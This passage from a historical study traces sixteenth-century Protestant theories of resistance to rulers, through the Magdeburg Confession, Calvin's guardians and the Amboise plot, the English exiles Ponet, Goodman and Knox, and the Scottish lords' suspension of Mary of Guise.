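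The scale has some odd results because it measures an injury more by what the ruler is trying to destroy than by bloodshed. If a king killed thirty people in a rage, the pastors would have preferred Christians to suffer the injury, but a decree against true worship, enforced by arms, could oblige a city to go to war before anyone had died. The rank an official needs in order to oppose an injury also falls as the injury becomes more serious.

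The pastors' reasoning could extend the duty to resist beyond magistrates. Muehlenberg stresses that they gave the right to resist tyrants only to magistrates, and Kearney finds no place where they told subjects to take up the sword against their rulers. Yet the pastors also described a father who brings scoundrels home to prostitute his wife and daughters, and said that the women would drive him off with stones if they had no other way to protect themselves. The women hold no public office, so their "station" can only be their place in the family. The Lutherans who wrote in 1547 that each person should resist "according to his estate" had run into the same difficulty. In the final part of the Confession, the pastors told Christians in general that they had a duty to defend the persecuted when prayers and petitions failed. They may have assumed that magistrates would lead, but the women in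 their comparison act without one.

### Who decides

The pastors named no court to decide which degree a ruler had reached, but left the matter to each magistrate's conscience and warned him to judge carefully. But whether Charles was attacking true worship was a theological question, and elsewhere in the Confession they listed the power to "hear and adjudicate questions of religion" among the powers of the church. In practice, the clergy would say whether the Emperor was destroying the faith, and the council would decide whether to close the gates.

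This worked in Magdeburg because the council and the clergy agreed, but it could not settle the matter for Lutherans generally. Melanchthon, who had written the Augsburg Confession, had as good a claim to interpret it as anyone alive, and he thought that Christians could accept many of the disputed ceremonies. A magistrate who followed his advice could honestly conclude that nobody was abolishing the Gospel in Saxony. The terms of the Interim made the question harder, because a settlement that Charles described as temporary does not look like an attempt to destroy good works "for all posterity". The pastors could reply that he had been pursuing the same end for years, and their preface traced the conflict back to the diet of Augsburg in 1530. But Lutherans elsewhere knew the same history and had reached different conclusions.

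### A council in a prince's place

Magdeburg's rank also made it a difficult case. If it was a free city, its council stood directly under the Emperor, roughly as Philip of Hesse did. If the archbishop was its lord, the council was more like the mayor of Torgau in Luther's comparison of 1530.

The pastors' argument did not depend on the answer, because they based the duty to resist on the work that God gives to every magistrate. A town councillor who punishes thieves and protects widows does that work just as a duke does. This was a change from most arguments of the 1530s, which fitted princes and the greater cities best. Benert notes that for Lutherans the princes and cities were themselves the "community", so they needed no mandate from below. On this view, the council of Magdeburg answered to God for its citizens and did not have to show that they had authorised it to fight.

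But extending the doctrine to lower officials revived Brenz's objection. A city council that claimed the right to resist as one of the lowest magistrates would find it harder than a prince did to deny that right to a village judge or guild warden who held some public authority and believed the council was attacking true religion.

### The siege and the surrender

In September 1550 Duke George of Mecklenburg led an army of mercenaries into the archbishopric and defeated the citizens' forces in open battle. Maurice then took command, with a commission to carry out the imperial ban and money from the Empire to pay for it. The citizens burned the ground outside the walls and shut the gates. The siege lasted from October 1550 until November 1551. Maurice relied mainly on blockade, and the defenders remained strong enough to raid his camps, capturing Duke George in one raid.

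Magdeburg surrendered on terms, although Muehlenberg writes that the siege was "lifted" after the defenders had withstood the Emperor's forces. The city had to ask Charles for pardon, pay 50,000 gulden, hand over twelve guns and admit a garrison. The formal terms also required it to pull down fortifications. Maurice privately assured the citizens that they could keep their religion and their liberties. The Lutheran pastors went on preaching, and the Interim did not come into force in the city.

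Maurice had his own reasons for being lenient. He had helped to arrange the surrender of his father-in-law, Philip of Hesse, in 1547, believing that Charles would not imprison Philip. Many princes, including Catholics, also resented the Emperor's Spanish troops and his growing power. Several northern Protestant princes had formed a defensive alliance early in 1550, and Maurice was negotiating with them and with Henry II of France while he was still besieging Magdeburg for the Emperor. In a treaty of January 1552, Henry promised money in return for the right to occupy Metz, Toul and Verdun, three cities of the Empire.

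In March 1552 Maurice marched south with his allies, and in May Charles had to flee from Innsbruck across the Alps. The Treaty of Passau, concluded that August, freed Philip and left the Lutherans in peace until another diet could meet. The diet met at Augsburg in 1555. Under the Peace of Augsburg, which replaced the Interim, princes who held to the Augsburg Confession could keep their faith and decide which religion their lands would follow, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave.

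The city deserves some of the credit for this. By holding out for more than a year, it denied Charles a quick victory in the north and gave Maurice a reason to keep an army in the field at the Empire's expense. Maurice kept many of these soldiers together after the surrender and used them against Charles a few months later. Still, it was Maurice, an elector who had fought on the Emperor's side, who defeated him. He did so with French money, for reasons that included his father-in-law's captivity and the independence of the princes. He could probably have found another pretext for raising troops. Without him or someone like him, Magdeburg would sooner or later have faced a harsher surrender.

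The Peace of 1555 also did not recognise the right to resist that the pastors had argued for, but it made resistance less necessary by giving rulers a legal right to their religion. Its main text did not clearly protect a Lutheran town under a Catholic archbishop. The Emperor's brother Ferdinand, who presided at the diet, issued a separate declaration in favour of such towns, but Catholics later disputed whether it was binding.

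### Was it the first statement of the doctrine?

On their web page *We are not swayed by the majesty or wealth of anyone*, Colvin's publishers call the Confession "the first document in the history of man" to set out the doctrine. This is wrong, since Philip of Hesse and Bucer had both argued for the doctrine by 1535. *A Global Sourcebook in Protestant Political Thought, Volume I*, an anthology by Rowley and van der Tol, includes Bugenhagen's 1529 piece on whether one may wage war for the sake of the Gospel and the theologians' 1530 declaration on the legal grounds for resistance.

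The Gospel Coalition makes the weaker claim that the Confession was the first systematic Protestant theory of resistance. This is easier to defend, although Bucer's work was also fairly systematic. Whitford (2005), in *From Speyer to Magdeburg*, is probably closest to the truth in arguing that the pastors combined several existing kinds of argument into a new interpretation of Romans 13, which encouraged the practice of resistance as well as the theory.

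A new English edition, translated by Christian Preus with a historical introduction and commentary by Ryan MacPherson, may make these debts easier to trace. The publisher lists it in its *2025 Professional Books Catalog* (2025). Luther Classical College, in *LCC's Board Chair and Academic Dean Collaborate for English Edition of Magdeburg Confession*, describes it as the first scholarly edition in English, with notes on the Latin and German wording and on connections to earlier Lutheran writings. The college is not a neutral source, since Preus chairs its board and MacPherson is its academic dean.

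The Magdeburg pastors went further than the theologians at Torgau, who had deferred to the lawyers. In 1550, with their city under the imperial ban, the pastors declared publicly that God commands lesser magistrates to resist, however low their rank, and specified the kind of injury that makes resistance a duty. Their example was easy to cite, and both John Knox and Beza later used it.

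## Calvin and the Amboise conspiracy, 1536–1562

John Calvin wrote a short defence of officials who restrain kings fourteen years before the Magdeburg pastors published their Confession. Calvin was a French exile, trained in law, who became the leading reformer of Geneva. He published his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* in 1536 and kept enlarging it until 1559. In the last chapter, on civil government, eleven sections (22–32 in the final numbering) discuss what subjects owe their rulers. These sections argue almost entirely for obedience. The exception is one long sentence in section 31, and Benert notes that Calvin left its Latin wording unchanged in every later edition.

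### Why private persons must obey

Calvin held that people owe honour to a ruler's office, whatever they think of the man. In section 25 he extended this to all princes, "by whatever means they have so become", which would seem to protect even a successful usurper. He compared a wicked king to a robber, an adulterer and an assassin, but thought God sends tyrants to punish a people for its sins.

Calvin's main proof was a passage in Jeremiah, where God gives many lands to Nebuchadnezzar, the king of Babylon who stormed Jerusalem, and tells the nations to serve him and live. Calvin expected readers to object that this command applied only to the Israelites. He answered that God gave the command because he had conferred the kingdom on Nebuchadnezzar, and that the same reason holds for anyone who has a kingdom. This was a large step from Jeremiah's claim to know God's decision about one conqueror,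 because Calvin treated possession of a throne as sufficient evidence of God's decision about every king.

Calvin also considered the objection that rulers have duties to their subjects. He agreed, but denied that subjects may stop obeying a ruler who neglects those duties. He argued that children must still obey harsh parents, and wives harsh husbands. The Magdeburg pastors later used the comparison with the family to support the opposite conclusion.

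Calvin allowed private persons only prayer, patience and disobedience. In section 32 he said that nobody may obey a command that contradicts God's, and cited Daniel, who kept praying after the king had forbidden it. In 1559 he added that this king had "virtually abrogated his own power" by setting himself against God. In his lectures on Daniel, published in 1561, he said that people should spit on the heads of such rulers rather than obey them. Some scholars think Calvin meant that a ruler who defies God loses his office. Tuininga (2014), in *Christ's Two Kingdoms*, argues that he loses authority only over the matter in question. Daniel's example supports Tuininga, because Daniel broke a single decree and then let the king's men throw him to the lions.

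In section 30 Calvin allowed that God sometimes frees a people by force. Some deliverers, such as Moses, had a direct call from God, and Calvin compared them to officers whom a king sends to punish his governors. Others, such as the Persians who conquered Babylon, served God's purpose without knowing it. The danger is that any rebel might claim to be another Moses. The historian Willem Nijenhuis thinks Calvin came to accept armed resistance by private persons near the end of his life. Nijenhuis relies chiefly on a sermon of 31 July 1562, in which Calvin told private persons as well as magistrates to resist evil and help the poor.

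Tuininga replies that a person can resist evil without taking up a sword. He also cites Calvin's 1563 commentary on Moses's killing of an Egyptian who was beating a Hebrew. Calvin wrote that private persons should help the oppressed as far as they can, but must leave the sword to judges. The commentary is better evidence than the sermon because it deals directly with the use of force.

### The guardians of the people's liberty

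"I speak only of private men," Calvin wrote in section 31, then turned to "popular magistrates" appointed to curb the tyranny of kings. His ancient examples were the Spartan ephors, the Roman tribunes, and the demarchs, who he thought had checked the senate at Athens. The demarchs are a poor example, because they were really the heads of local districts. He added that the three Estates "perhaps" have a similar power in each kingdom when they hold their chief assemblies. He said he would not forbid such officials to oppose a king's violence, and would accuse them of "nefarious perfidy" if they ignored it.

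Calvin was sure that an official appointed to restrain a king must do so, but his "perhaps" left open whether the Estates of France, or of any other realm, were such officials. That depended on each kingdom's constitution, and a theologian could not settle it from Scripture. He also mentioned only the power the Estates have when assembled. The French Estates General had last met in 1484, and a tyrant could avoid this check by never summoning them. Calvin did not say whether anyone else could act when the Estates were not meeting.

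Calvin's charge of betrayal follows from the limits he placed on private persons. In section 23 he wrote that they should feel that their hands are tied in public affairs, and that only the magistrate's hand is free. If the magistrate then does nothing, the people have no lawful defender. They have also relied on someone who accepted the task of protecting them, which is why Calvin called the magistrate's silence fraudulent as well as cowardly. In section 8 he similarly called magistrates traitors to their office and country if they are careless of the liberty they are supposed to guard.

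Scholars disagree about how far these guardians may go. Calvin's Latin verb was *intercedere*, the word for a Roman tribune's veto, and Irmgard Höss takes it to mean only peaceful opposition. But the French version has "oppose and resist". Benert also points to a late sermon on 1 Samuel, in which Calvin said the magistrates and Estates responsible for the commonwealth could keep a prince to his duty and even "coerce" him. This makes Höss's reading difficult. Still, Calvin did not say in section 31 that the guardians could depose a king.

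The exception is much narrower than the Magdeburg doctrine, which bound even the lowest magistrates. Calvin wrote about officials whose specific job was to restrain kings, and an ordinary town council might not qualify. Elsewhere he was less strict. In a sermon of November 1545, shortly after hearing that war threatened the German Lutherans, he said that believers could use the sword under a Christian prince whom God had given them.

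Kurt Wolzendorff and Josef Bohatec held that Calvin was only acknowledging powers that existing law gave to certain bodies. Hans Baron thought that Calvin wanted kings to share power with other magistrates as a matter of principle, and Benert agrees. Calvin's revisions support Baron. In 1543 Calvin added that aristocracy, or a mixture of aristocracy and popular government, is far better than the alternatives. In 1559 he explained that kings rarely control themselves, so it is safer for several people to govern and correct one another. But he also warned subjects under another form of government not to try to change it, so a Frenchman could not use this preference to justify setting up new guardians.

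### Did the guardians' authority come from the people?

Calvin wrote that the guardians hold their position "by the ordinance of God". Lloyd's *Calvin and the Duty of Guardians to Resist* (1981) describes a long dispute between scholars who think this phrase rules out any authority from the people and those who find a democratic element in the passage.

The democratic reading relies mainly on Calvin's examples. The Spartans elected their ephors and the Roman plebeians their tribunes, and earlier writers had treated both as agents of the community. Quentin Skinner therefore takes Calvin's popular magistrates to be officers responsible to the people who elected them. Calvin also praised elections in his commentary on Micah, where he said that a people is best off when it can choose its shepherds by common consent, and that hereditary kingship does not seem consistent with liberty.

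García-Alonso (2020), in *Calvin's political theology in context*, defends the other reading, arguing that the people accept rulers whom God has chosen but do not give them their power. Part of her case, taken from Walter Ullmann, rests on the Latin word for guardian, *tutor*. In Roman law a *tutor* looked after a child who could not yet act for himself. Calvin had studied law and would have known this, so his use of the word implied that the people were legally incapable of acting in politics.

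Calvin's other writings mostly support García-Alonso. In his commentary on 1 Peter, he said that God sends the governors whom Peter describes, although the obvious reading is that the emperor sends them. He also wrote that magistrates are God's ministers whether the people elect them or someone imposes them. An election can therefore decide who will hold an office without being the source of its power. A passage in section 23 fits neither reading well. There Calvin described officials who act on a prince's orders as the prince's "hands", which suggests that their authority comes from him. This may be why Calvin looked for guardians among officials whose task was to oppose kings.

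A guardian has to use his power for his ward's benefit, and a Roman ward who grew up could sue him for mismanagement. But in Calvin's account the people never come of age. If their guardians betray them, God will judge the guardians, but the people can't dismiss them or act in their place. Beza and other Calvinists later avoided this result by giving the community its own authority.

### The plot against the Guises

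Calvin soon had to apply his rule to a real conspiracy. In July 1559 Henry II of France died after a jousting accident and left the throne to his fifteen-year-old son, Francis II. The Duke of Guise and his brother, the Cardinal of Lorraine, were uncles of the new king's wife, Mary Stuart. They took control of the government and were determined to suppress Protestantism. The Guises were not princes of the blood, so they had rivals with a better claim by birth to govern. These were Antoine de Bourbon, who was king of the small realm of Navarre and first prince of the blood, and his younger brother Louis, prince of Condé.

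The Guises' opponents made a legal case against them, which ran roughly as follows.

1. Francis is too young to govern for himself.
2. A king who cannot yet exercise his power cannot delegate it to ministers of his own choice.
3. While the king is a minor, the princes of the blood should have the leading part in government.
4. The Guises therefore hold power without any right to it, and nobody has to obey them.

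This case had the advantage of not challenging the king's own title. It treated the Guises as usurpers within his government, so their opponents could claim to attack them out of loyalty to Francis. But its first step was weak. Since 1374, French kings had legally come of age in their fourteenth year, so Francis could choose his own ministers, and he had chosen the Guises. The argument's reliance on the Guises' lack of title is also hard to reconcile with Calvin's teaching in section 25 that subjects should not ask how their rulers came to power.

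Jean du Barry, lord of La Renaudie, a nobleman from Périgord, organised the plot. He met other discontented gentlemen at Nantes early in 1560, and they planned to enter the court with armed men, seize the Guises and petition the king. A lawyer named des Avenelles betrayed them. The court moved to the castle of Amboise on the Loire, and in March royal troops caught the conspirators as they arrived in small bands. La Renaudie died in the fighting. *Growth of Protestantism, 1560-1561* calls the reprisals a massacre, and García-Alonso puts the dead at 1,500. The plot strengthened the Duke of Guise, whom Francis made lieutenant-general of the kingdom on 17 March.

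### Calvin's conditions

The plotters needed a prince of the blood, because without one they were private men attacking the king's ministers. Antoine would not lead them. Many people suspected his brother Condé was their secret leader, and Condé offered to fight anyone who accused him of it. Historians still disagree about his role. García-Alonso writes that neither brother backed the conspiracy.

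Calvin gave his own version in April 1561, in a letter to Gaspard de Coligny, the Admiral of France and a leading Protestant. He recalled that a man had come to consult him about the Guises. Calvin had told him that all good subjects could lawfully give armed help if the princes of the blood demanded their rights for the common good and the Parlement joined them. When the man asked whether a prince who was not the first in rank would be enough, Calvin had said no.

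On this account, it makes little difference whether Condé was involved. His elder brother Antoine had the best claim to lead the government during a minority, and Condé could not take over that claim while Antoine was alive and unwilling to act. Condé was a great nobleman, but he had no more public authority in this matter than La Renaudie. Calvin did not explain the second condition in the part of the letter that García-Alonso quotes, but he presumably wanted a court to confirm that the princes were enforcing the law, since otherwise they would be judging their own claim to power.

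These conditions are stricter than those of the Magdeburg doctrine, because Antoine's refusal prevented anyone below him from acting. They also differ from section 31. Calvin had called silent guardians traitors, but he did not let anyone else act in their place. He also relied on a prince and a law court, neither of which he had named in 1536, rather than on the Estates. Benert reports that Calvin distrusted the Estates General at this time because he feared the Guises would control it.

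Calvin's letter calls for some caution because he wrote it a year after the plot failed, when he had good reason to distance himself from it. Several conspirators had lived in Geneva and seen its pastors daily. Max Engammare, who edited Calvin's sermon on Genesis of 23 March 1560, reads the sermon as justifying armed resistance to idolatrous tyranny. García-Alonso thinks that Calvin still required a prince of the blood or an inferior magistrate to lead such resistance. She also notes that he had hoped to spread the Reformation in France peacefully by converting nobles, which makes his opposition to La Renaudie plausible.

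Calvin's conduct later in 1560 confirms only part of his account. Another group, led locally by a nobleman named Maligny, planned to seize Lyon. According to García-Alonso, Calvin supported this plan because he believed Antoine would lead it. He collected money from the French churches and added considerable sums of his own. But Antoine was slow to move, the men in Lyon acted too soon, and the rising failed.

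García-Alonso takes the contrast between Amboise and Lyon as proof that Calvin applied one rule consistently. She is probably right about the condition concerning the first prince of the blood. But no parlement had joined the Lyon plot, so Calvin either thought he could do without one or described his conditions to Coligny more strictly than he had applied them a few months earlier.

Francis had Condé arrested that autumn, and judges condemned him to death. Condé survived because the king died in December 1560. The new king, Charles IX, was ten years old, and his mother, Catherine de' Medici, governed for him.

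### Condé's war on the king's behalf

Catherine tried to keep the peace with an edict of 17 January 1562 that allowed Protestants to worship outside town walls. On 1 March the Duke of Guise and his men attacked a Protestant congregation at Vassy in Champagne, killing more than fifty people and wounding about a hundred. Guise then went to Paris, and he and his allies brought Catherine and the king there from Fontainebleau. Condé seized Orléans in early April and called the Protestant nobility to arms.

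In a declaration of 8 April, Condé said that he was defending the authority of the king and the government of the queen mother. He claimed that Guise and his allies were holding them both captive and had broken the king's edict. He offered to disarm if they did the same. He also had letters in which Catherine had asked him to protect her and her children. He did not say that Charles was a tyrant or that lesser magistrates could oppose their king.

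Calvin supported Condé, although neither condition in his letter to Coligny was now met. Antoine had joined the Catholic side, and the Parlement of Paris was hostile to the Protestants. Tuininga says that Calvin defended the Huguenot cause on constitutional grounds and out of loyalty to the monarchy. Condé had a better legal case than La Renaudie because the king was now unquestionably a minor, an edict in his name protected Protestant worship, and Catherine de' Medici, who governed for him, had asked for help.

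If Condé's account was true, he was fighting subjects who had seized the king, not resisting the king himself, and any loyal officer could have done the same. Romans 13 would have justified him, and he would not have needed the doctrine of the lesser magistrates. But Catherine and Charles soon declared that they were free, and the army sent against Condé marched in the king's name. Condé had to answer that the two had spoken under pressure. He was now deciding for himself which of the king's commands were genuine and using force against the rest. In practice this was resistance, even if he believed he was serving Charles.

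Both sides had reason to maintain that Condé was loyal to the king. The claim let Condé recruit nobles who would never have fought against their king, and it let the crown make peace without admitting that the revolt was justified. When the war ended in March 1563, the Edict of Amboise declared that Condé had acted with good intentions and in the king's service. But this defence worked only while people could blame someone else for the king's acts. The Huguenots could no longer rely on it after August 1572, when Charles IX, by then an adult, publicly took responsibility for the killing of their leaders in Paris.

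## The English exiles and the Scottish lords, 1554–1579

Mary I, a Catholic, became queen of England in July 1553. Her first Parliament repealed the Protestant laws of her half-brother Edward VI, and in November 1554 her third asked the pope to take England back into the Catholic Church. Most of the nobility accepted this once they knew they could keep the monastic land they had acquired. From February 1555 the government burned nearly 300 Protestants for heresy. About 800 others went abroad, mostly to German and Swiss cities.

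The Magdeburg pastors had written for a council that was willing to shut the city's gates. The English exiles had no such council to write for, because the men who should have restrained Mary had voted for her laws, and local justices were enforcing them. Sir Thomas Wyatt, a Kentish knight, had marched on London early in 1554 to stop her marriage to Philip of Spain, but London kept him out and he was executed.

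John Knox, a Scottish preacher who had worked in England under Edward, asked Heinrich Bullinger, the chief pastor of Zurich, several questions about obedience to rulers. Banner of Truth's *On Obedience to Lawful Magistrates* reprints them with Bullinger's answers of March 1554. Knox asked which side the godly should take if a Protestant nobility resisted an idolatrous sovereign. Bullinger would not give a general rule and left the decision to people who knew the circumstances. Over the next four years the exiles faced the harder case, in which the nobility did not resist at all.

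### Ponet: office as a trust

John Ponet lost the bishopric of Winchester when Mary came to power. He wrote *A Short Treatise of Politique Power* in Strasbourg in 1556, the year he died. Senate House Library's catalogue entry for a 1642 reprint describes the treatise as more a work of political theory than any other tract against Mary. Peardon (2023) traces its account of subjects' natural rights to a bill of 1555 through which the crown tried to take the exiles' property. The House of Commons defeated the bill, so English officials were evidently willing to stand up to Mary over land.

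Ponet, in *A Short Treatise on Political Power*, argued that God instituted political power after the Flood but left each people to decide how many should rule them. Kings therefore hold their authority on trust from the people. Ponet compared a king to an agent: "men may revoke their proxies and letters of Attorney, when it pleased them," and they have all the more reason to do so when the agent abuses his power. He also argued from church law that if the Church could depose a pope, who claimed a higher dignity than any king, a realm could surely depose its king. The Council of Constance had removed rival popes, and England had already deposed Edward II and Richard II.

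The duty to act fell first on the nobility and members of Parliament. Ponet dropped Calvin's "perhaps" about the Estates and said that God had provided the German diet and the parliaments of France and England to keep rulers from oppressing the people. He also said that ordinary judges should summon a king who robbed his subjects or killed them unlawfully, as they would any other thief or murderer.

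Ponet judged negligent officials harshly. In private business, he wrote, a man who neglects affairs he has taken on for someone else must pay for the damage and loses his good name, and members of Parliament had taken on the affairs of a whole realm. He also rejected their likely excuses. A hired shepherd cannot plead ignorance when the sheep come to harm. Eve was punished even though the serpent had deceived her, and Adam gained nothing by saying he had not dared to displease his wife.

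If the nobles and Parliament still did nothing, Ponet offered the people three remedies.

1. They could complain to a minister, who has the power to excommunicate kings. Ambrose shut the emperor Theodosius out of church for months after a massacre, until he repented.
2. The minister might care more about his bishopric, and nobles and commoners might distrust each other too much to act together. For this case Ponet recounted biblical killings by individuals, such as Ehud's stabbing of King Eglon, and left readers to judge them by their own consciences.
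3. If nobody could or dared do anything else, they still had penance and prayer.

Ponet's general rule was that a private man may kill a tyrant only if God specially moves him to do it or common authority permits it. He seems to have had in mind cases where the whole state neglects to punish a tyrant, or where the prince and nobles conspire against the country. He plainly thought England was such a case. The first condition is a poor safeguard, since nobody else can check whether God has moved a man to act.

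Ponet's version of the Ehud story also goes further than his rule. He described Eglon as an idolater who ruled with the help of foreign troops, and compared them to Italians and Spaniards. He noted that Ehud told nobody his plan, because some Judas would have betrayed him. An Englishman who wanted to kill Mary or Philip could have read this as practical advice.

Ponet compared a king to an agent whom the people can dismiss for betraying their trust. By the same reasoning, they should be able to dismiss a Parliament that betrays them and act for themselves. Ponet did not say whether they could, and sent them to a minister instead.

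### Goodman: the promise made in baptism

Christopher Goodman, a pastor of the English congregation in Geneva, was prepared to let the people act for themselves. On 1 January 1558 he published *How Superior Powers Ought To Be Obeyed By Their Subjects*, an enlarged version of a sermon on the apostles' refusal to obey the council in Jerusalem when it ordered them to stop preaching. Goodman still gave the first responsibility to officials, including mayors, sheriffs, aldermen, justices, and even constables and bailiffs. But he argued that their failure did not excuse anyone else.

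1. God commanded Israel to put to death anyone who tempted others to idolatry, even a brother or a wife. He made no exception for kings and queens.
2. He gave this command to the whole people, although carrying it out is chiefly the magistrates' job.
3. At Sinai the people promised to do whatever God said, without adding "if the rulers will". Christians make the same promise in baptism.
4. So when officials stop doing their duty, the people are in effect without officials, and "God gives the sword into the hands of the people."
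5. Rulers who use their authority against God's law are private persons, and the people may try and punish them.

The Saxon jurists of 1530 had used this last idea only to justify self-defence, but Goodman used it to argue that subjects may put their queen to death.

Goodman's best example of the people acting without a magistrate was the war that eleven tribes of Israel fought against the tribe of Benjamin, some of whose men had raped a Levite's concubine. He expected readers to object that Israel, unlike England, had no ruler at the time, and he answered that a tyrant is worse than no ruler at all. His other main example is weaker. In Joshua's time the Israelites took up arms against some of their own tribes, who had built an altar across the Jordan and seemed to be abandoning God. Goodman praised their zeal but admitted that they had been mistaken about the altar. They learned this before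 any fighting began, but a crowd that set out to execute idolaters might not discover its mistake in time.

Goodman was much more cautious about what English Protestants should do. He knew that they disagreed among themselves and that most of the country might be Catholic, so he told them not to rush into danger but to pray and look for a captain, as the Jews had turned to Jonathan after the death of Judas Maccabeus. In Goodman's view, Wyatt had been such a captain, and his chief mistake was to talk more about his country than about religion. Goodman defended Wyatt because his cause was just, and did not claim that Wyatt held any office that entitled him to fight the queen. If all the officials had abandoned God, as they seemed to have done in England, and the faithful were few and weak, then the faithful could only pray, die as martyrs or flee. So although Goodman's theory differed from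 Calvin's, his advice for the England of 1558 was similar.

Mary died that November and her Protestant half-sister Elizabeth succeeded her, which made the book an embarrassment. Goodman later recanted, though Brooks quotes a hostile writer who thought he had not recanted enough. Goodman denied that private people may execute their princes, which seemed to leave that power to magistrates and parliaments. But he also said that God does not "ordinarily" give the people the sword, which implied that God sometimes does. The hostile writer had read him correctly, since Goodman had retreated only to something like the doctrine of the lesser magistrates, with an exception for emergencies.

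### Knox: one letter to the nobles, another to the people

Knox had preached in Scotland in 1555 and 1556. After he left, the Scottish bishops condemned him as a heretic and burned a picture of him. In July 1558 he published two replies in Geneva, one addressed to the nobility and Estates and the other to the common people.

In *The Appellation*, Knox appealed from the bishops to a general council of the Church and asked the nobles to protect him until it met. He was applying the usual doctrine to bishops before applying it to kings. He had to show that laymen could protect a man whom the clergy had condemned for heresy. His precedents were Jeremiah, whom the priests sentenced to death and the princes of Judah set free, and Paul, who appealed from the priests of Jerusalem to Caesar. Knox called the nobles "lawful powers by God appointed" and argued that they would share in the guilt if they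 let an innocent man die.

Later in the same work, Knox extended the duty to punish idolatry to the whole people as well as kings, and to each person as far as he was able. He also thought that the English could lawfully punish Mary Tudor, whom he called Jezebel after the idolatrous queen of Israel. Iseda (伊勢田) translates this part into Japanese in *ジョン・ノックスによる宗教改革文書（2）*.

Knox, in *A Letter Addressed to the Commonalty of Scotland*, asked for less. He accepted that God had set rulers over subjects in civil matters, but said that all were equal in their need of salvation, just as rich and poor Israelites had each paid half a shekel for the Tabernacle. A subject therefore could not leave religion to his prince, any more than he could safely drink poison because his prince was drinking it. The people should first ask their superiors for true preachers. If their superiors refused, Knox wrote,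 "most justly ye may provide true teachers for yourselves." The people could also defend these teachers against all persecutors and withhold the clergy's income until the clergy did their duty. Knox did not tell the people to punish or depose anyone. But if the government sent soldiers to arrest a preacher, the people would have to fight the soldiers to follow his advice, and he did not say that a magistrate had to lead them.

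According to the historian Jane Dawson, Knox expected more of the English than of the Scots because he believed that England had entered a covenant with God when it became officially Protestant under Edward VI, and that Mary Tudor was leading it into apostasy. Scotland had never been officially Protestant. If she is right, the people's duty to punish an idolatrous ruler depended on whether an earlier government had made the country Protestant, and magistrates mattered more to Knox's theory than his language about "every member" suggests.

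Knox was also notorious for his *First Blast of the Trumpet*, an attack on government by women. In *John Knoxe to the Reader*, a postscript to the *Appellation*, he put off the promised second blast until his critics had replied. But he listed what he meant to argue, including that people who had rashly chosen a wicked ruler could depose him.

In the thirty-five years from Luther to Knox, ideas about who could use force changed more than ideas about disobedience. Luther had already told people to disobey wicked commands in 1523, so Galuppo's *Da reforma à revolução* (2019) is too simple in describing the period as a movement from total submission to encouraging people to disobey unjust laws.

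### The lords suspend a regent

Scotland, unlike England, had nobles ready to act. In December 1557 several signed a bond to defend Protestant preachers. Two weeks later, probably before he had heard of it, Knox wrote the letter now printed as *Knox to the Protestant nobility, 17 December 1557*. He warned the lords to obey the established authority in everything lawful and to ask for its consent to reform. If the authority refused, they could provide for preaching anyway and defend their brethren.

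That authority was Mary of Guise, sister of the Duke of Guise whom the Amboise plotters later tried to seize. She had governed Scotland since 1554 for her daughter, Mary Queen of Scots, who lived in France and had married the future Francis II. Knox returned in May 1559, and after he preached at Perth a crowd wrecked the town's religious houses. The regent raised troops, and the Protestant nobles, who called themselves the Lords of the Congregation, took up arms. By the autumn they had won over the Duke of Châtelherault, who was next in line to the throne, and the regent was bringing in French soldiers and fortifying Leith, the port of Edinburgh.

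On 21 October the lords met in Edinburgh with lesser landowners and townsmen to decide whether to remove the regent. Knox's *History of the Reformation* describes the meeting. The preacher John Willock, asked first for his opinion, said that God appoints rulers but usually removes them through other people, as when King Asa removed his mother and Jehu overthrew Joram. He argued that because the regent had denied her subjects justice, held to idolatry and ignored the nobles' advice, her "born counsellors" could take away her authority. Knox agreed, provided that the lords stayed loyal to Mary and Francis, did not act out of private malice, and let the regent return if she repented. Everyone present then voted, and they suspended her.

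The lords said little about religion in the act they published. They complained that the regent, Mary of Guise, had brought in French troops with their families, turned the people of Leith out of their homes, debased the coinage, and given offices to foreigners. They claimed to act in the name of Francis and Mary, who had not authorised them. Condé made a similar claim in France in 1562.

The lords had a fairly good case as lesser magistrates. Châtelherault had roughly the rank Calvin required of a leader, that of first prince of the blood, and he had been regent before Mary of Guise. A regent holds a delegated office, so removing her is a smaller step than deposing a queen. But Mary, Queen of Scots, and Francis had the best claim to remove the regent, and they supported her. The lords had not called a parliament either.

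The suspension had little immediate effect. The regent's troops drove the lords out of Edinburgh in November, and the lords recovered only because Elizabeth sent a fleet and an army in 1560. Mary of Guise died that June, and in July the French agreed to withdraw. In August a Scottish parliament rejected the pope's authority and banned the Mass.

### Knox and Lethington, 1564

Mary Queen of Scots returned to Scotland in 1561, widowed and still Catholic, and heard Mass in her private chapel. In June 1564 several of her councillors met Knox and other ministers in Edinburgh to discuss his preaching against her. William Maitland of Lethington, her secretary and one of the lords who had opposed her mother, did most of the arguing. Knox's *History* is again the main source, so Lethington may have argued better than it suggests.

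Knox and Lethington agreed that the queen's Mass was idolatry but disagreed about who could stop it. Knox said God's law condemned idolaters to death and God's people should carry out the sentence. Lethington answered that God had never told a people to punish its king. When Knox cited Jehu, Lethington said Jehu was already a king when he killed Joram, and that extraordinary acts were not examples for others to follow. Knox replied that Jehu had been a subject until the prophet's messenger came to him.

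Lethington then read out passages in which Luther, Melanchthon, Bucer and Calvin told Christians to obey their rulers. Knox said that these writers had been advising scattered Christians who had no power to do anything but obey. This was a fair description of some of the passages, but hardly of Calvin's *Institutes*, which treats possession of a throne as itself proof that God has granted it. Knox produced the Magdeburg Confession in his support and asked Lethington to read the names of the pastors who had signed it. Lethington said they were "*homines obscuri*" (obscure men), and Knox answered, "*Dei tamen servi*" (servants of God all the same).

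The pastors' fame was irrelevant. Lethington could have objected that the pastors had told magistrates to resist an emperor who was attacking their city, not told a people to put down the private worship of a queen who was leaving Protestant churches alone. The Confession would have supported Knox if he had asked the Scottish nobles to defend their own churches against her.

Another minister, John Craig, gave Knox better support. He recalled a disputation at Bologna about ten years earlier, where a scholar had argued that those who choose or admit a ruler may depose him if he breaks his oath to them. Someone objected that Bologna was a commonwealth and Scotland a kingdom. Craig replied that every kingdom is a commonwealth, or should be. The meeting broke up without a decision.

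### The abdication of 1567 and Buchanan's tyrannicide

In February 1567 conspirators murdered Mary's second husband, Lord Darnley. Three months later she married the Earl of Bothwell, whom most people thought guilty of the murder. A group of nobles raised an army against the couple, and Mary surrendered in June. They held her in Lochleven Castle, where on 24 July she signed papers giving up the crown to her thirteen-month-old son, James. In them she said she was tired of governing, but she later said she had signed in fear of her life.

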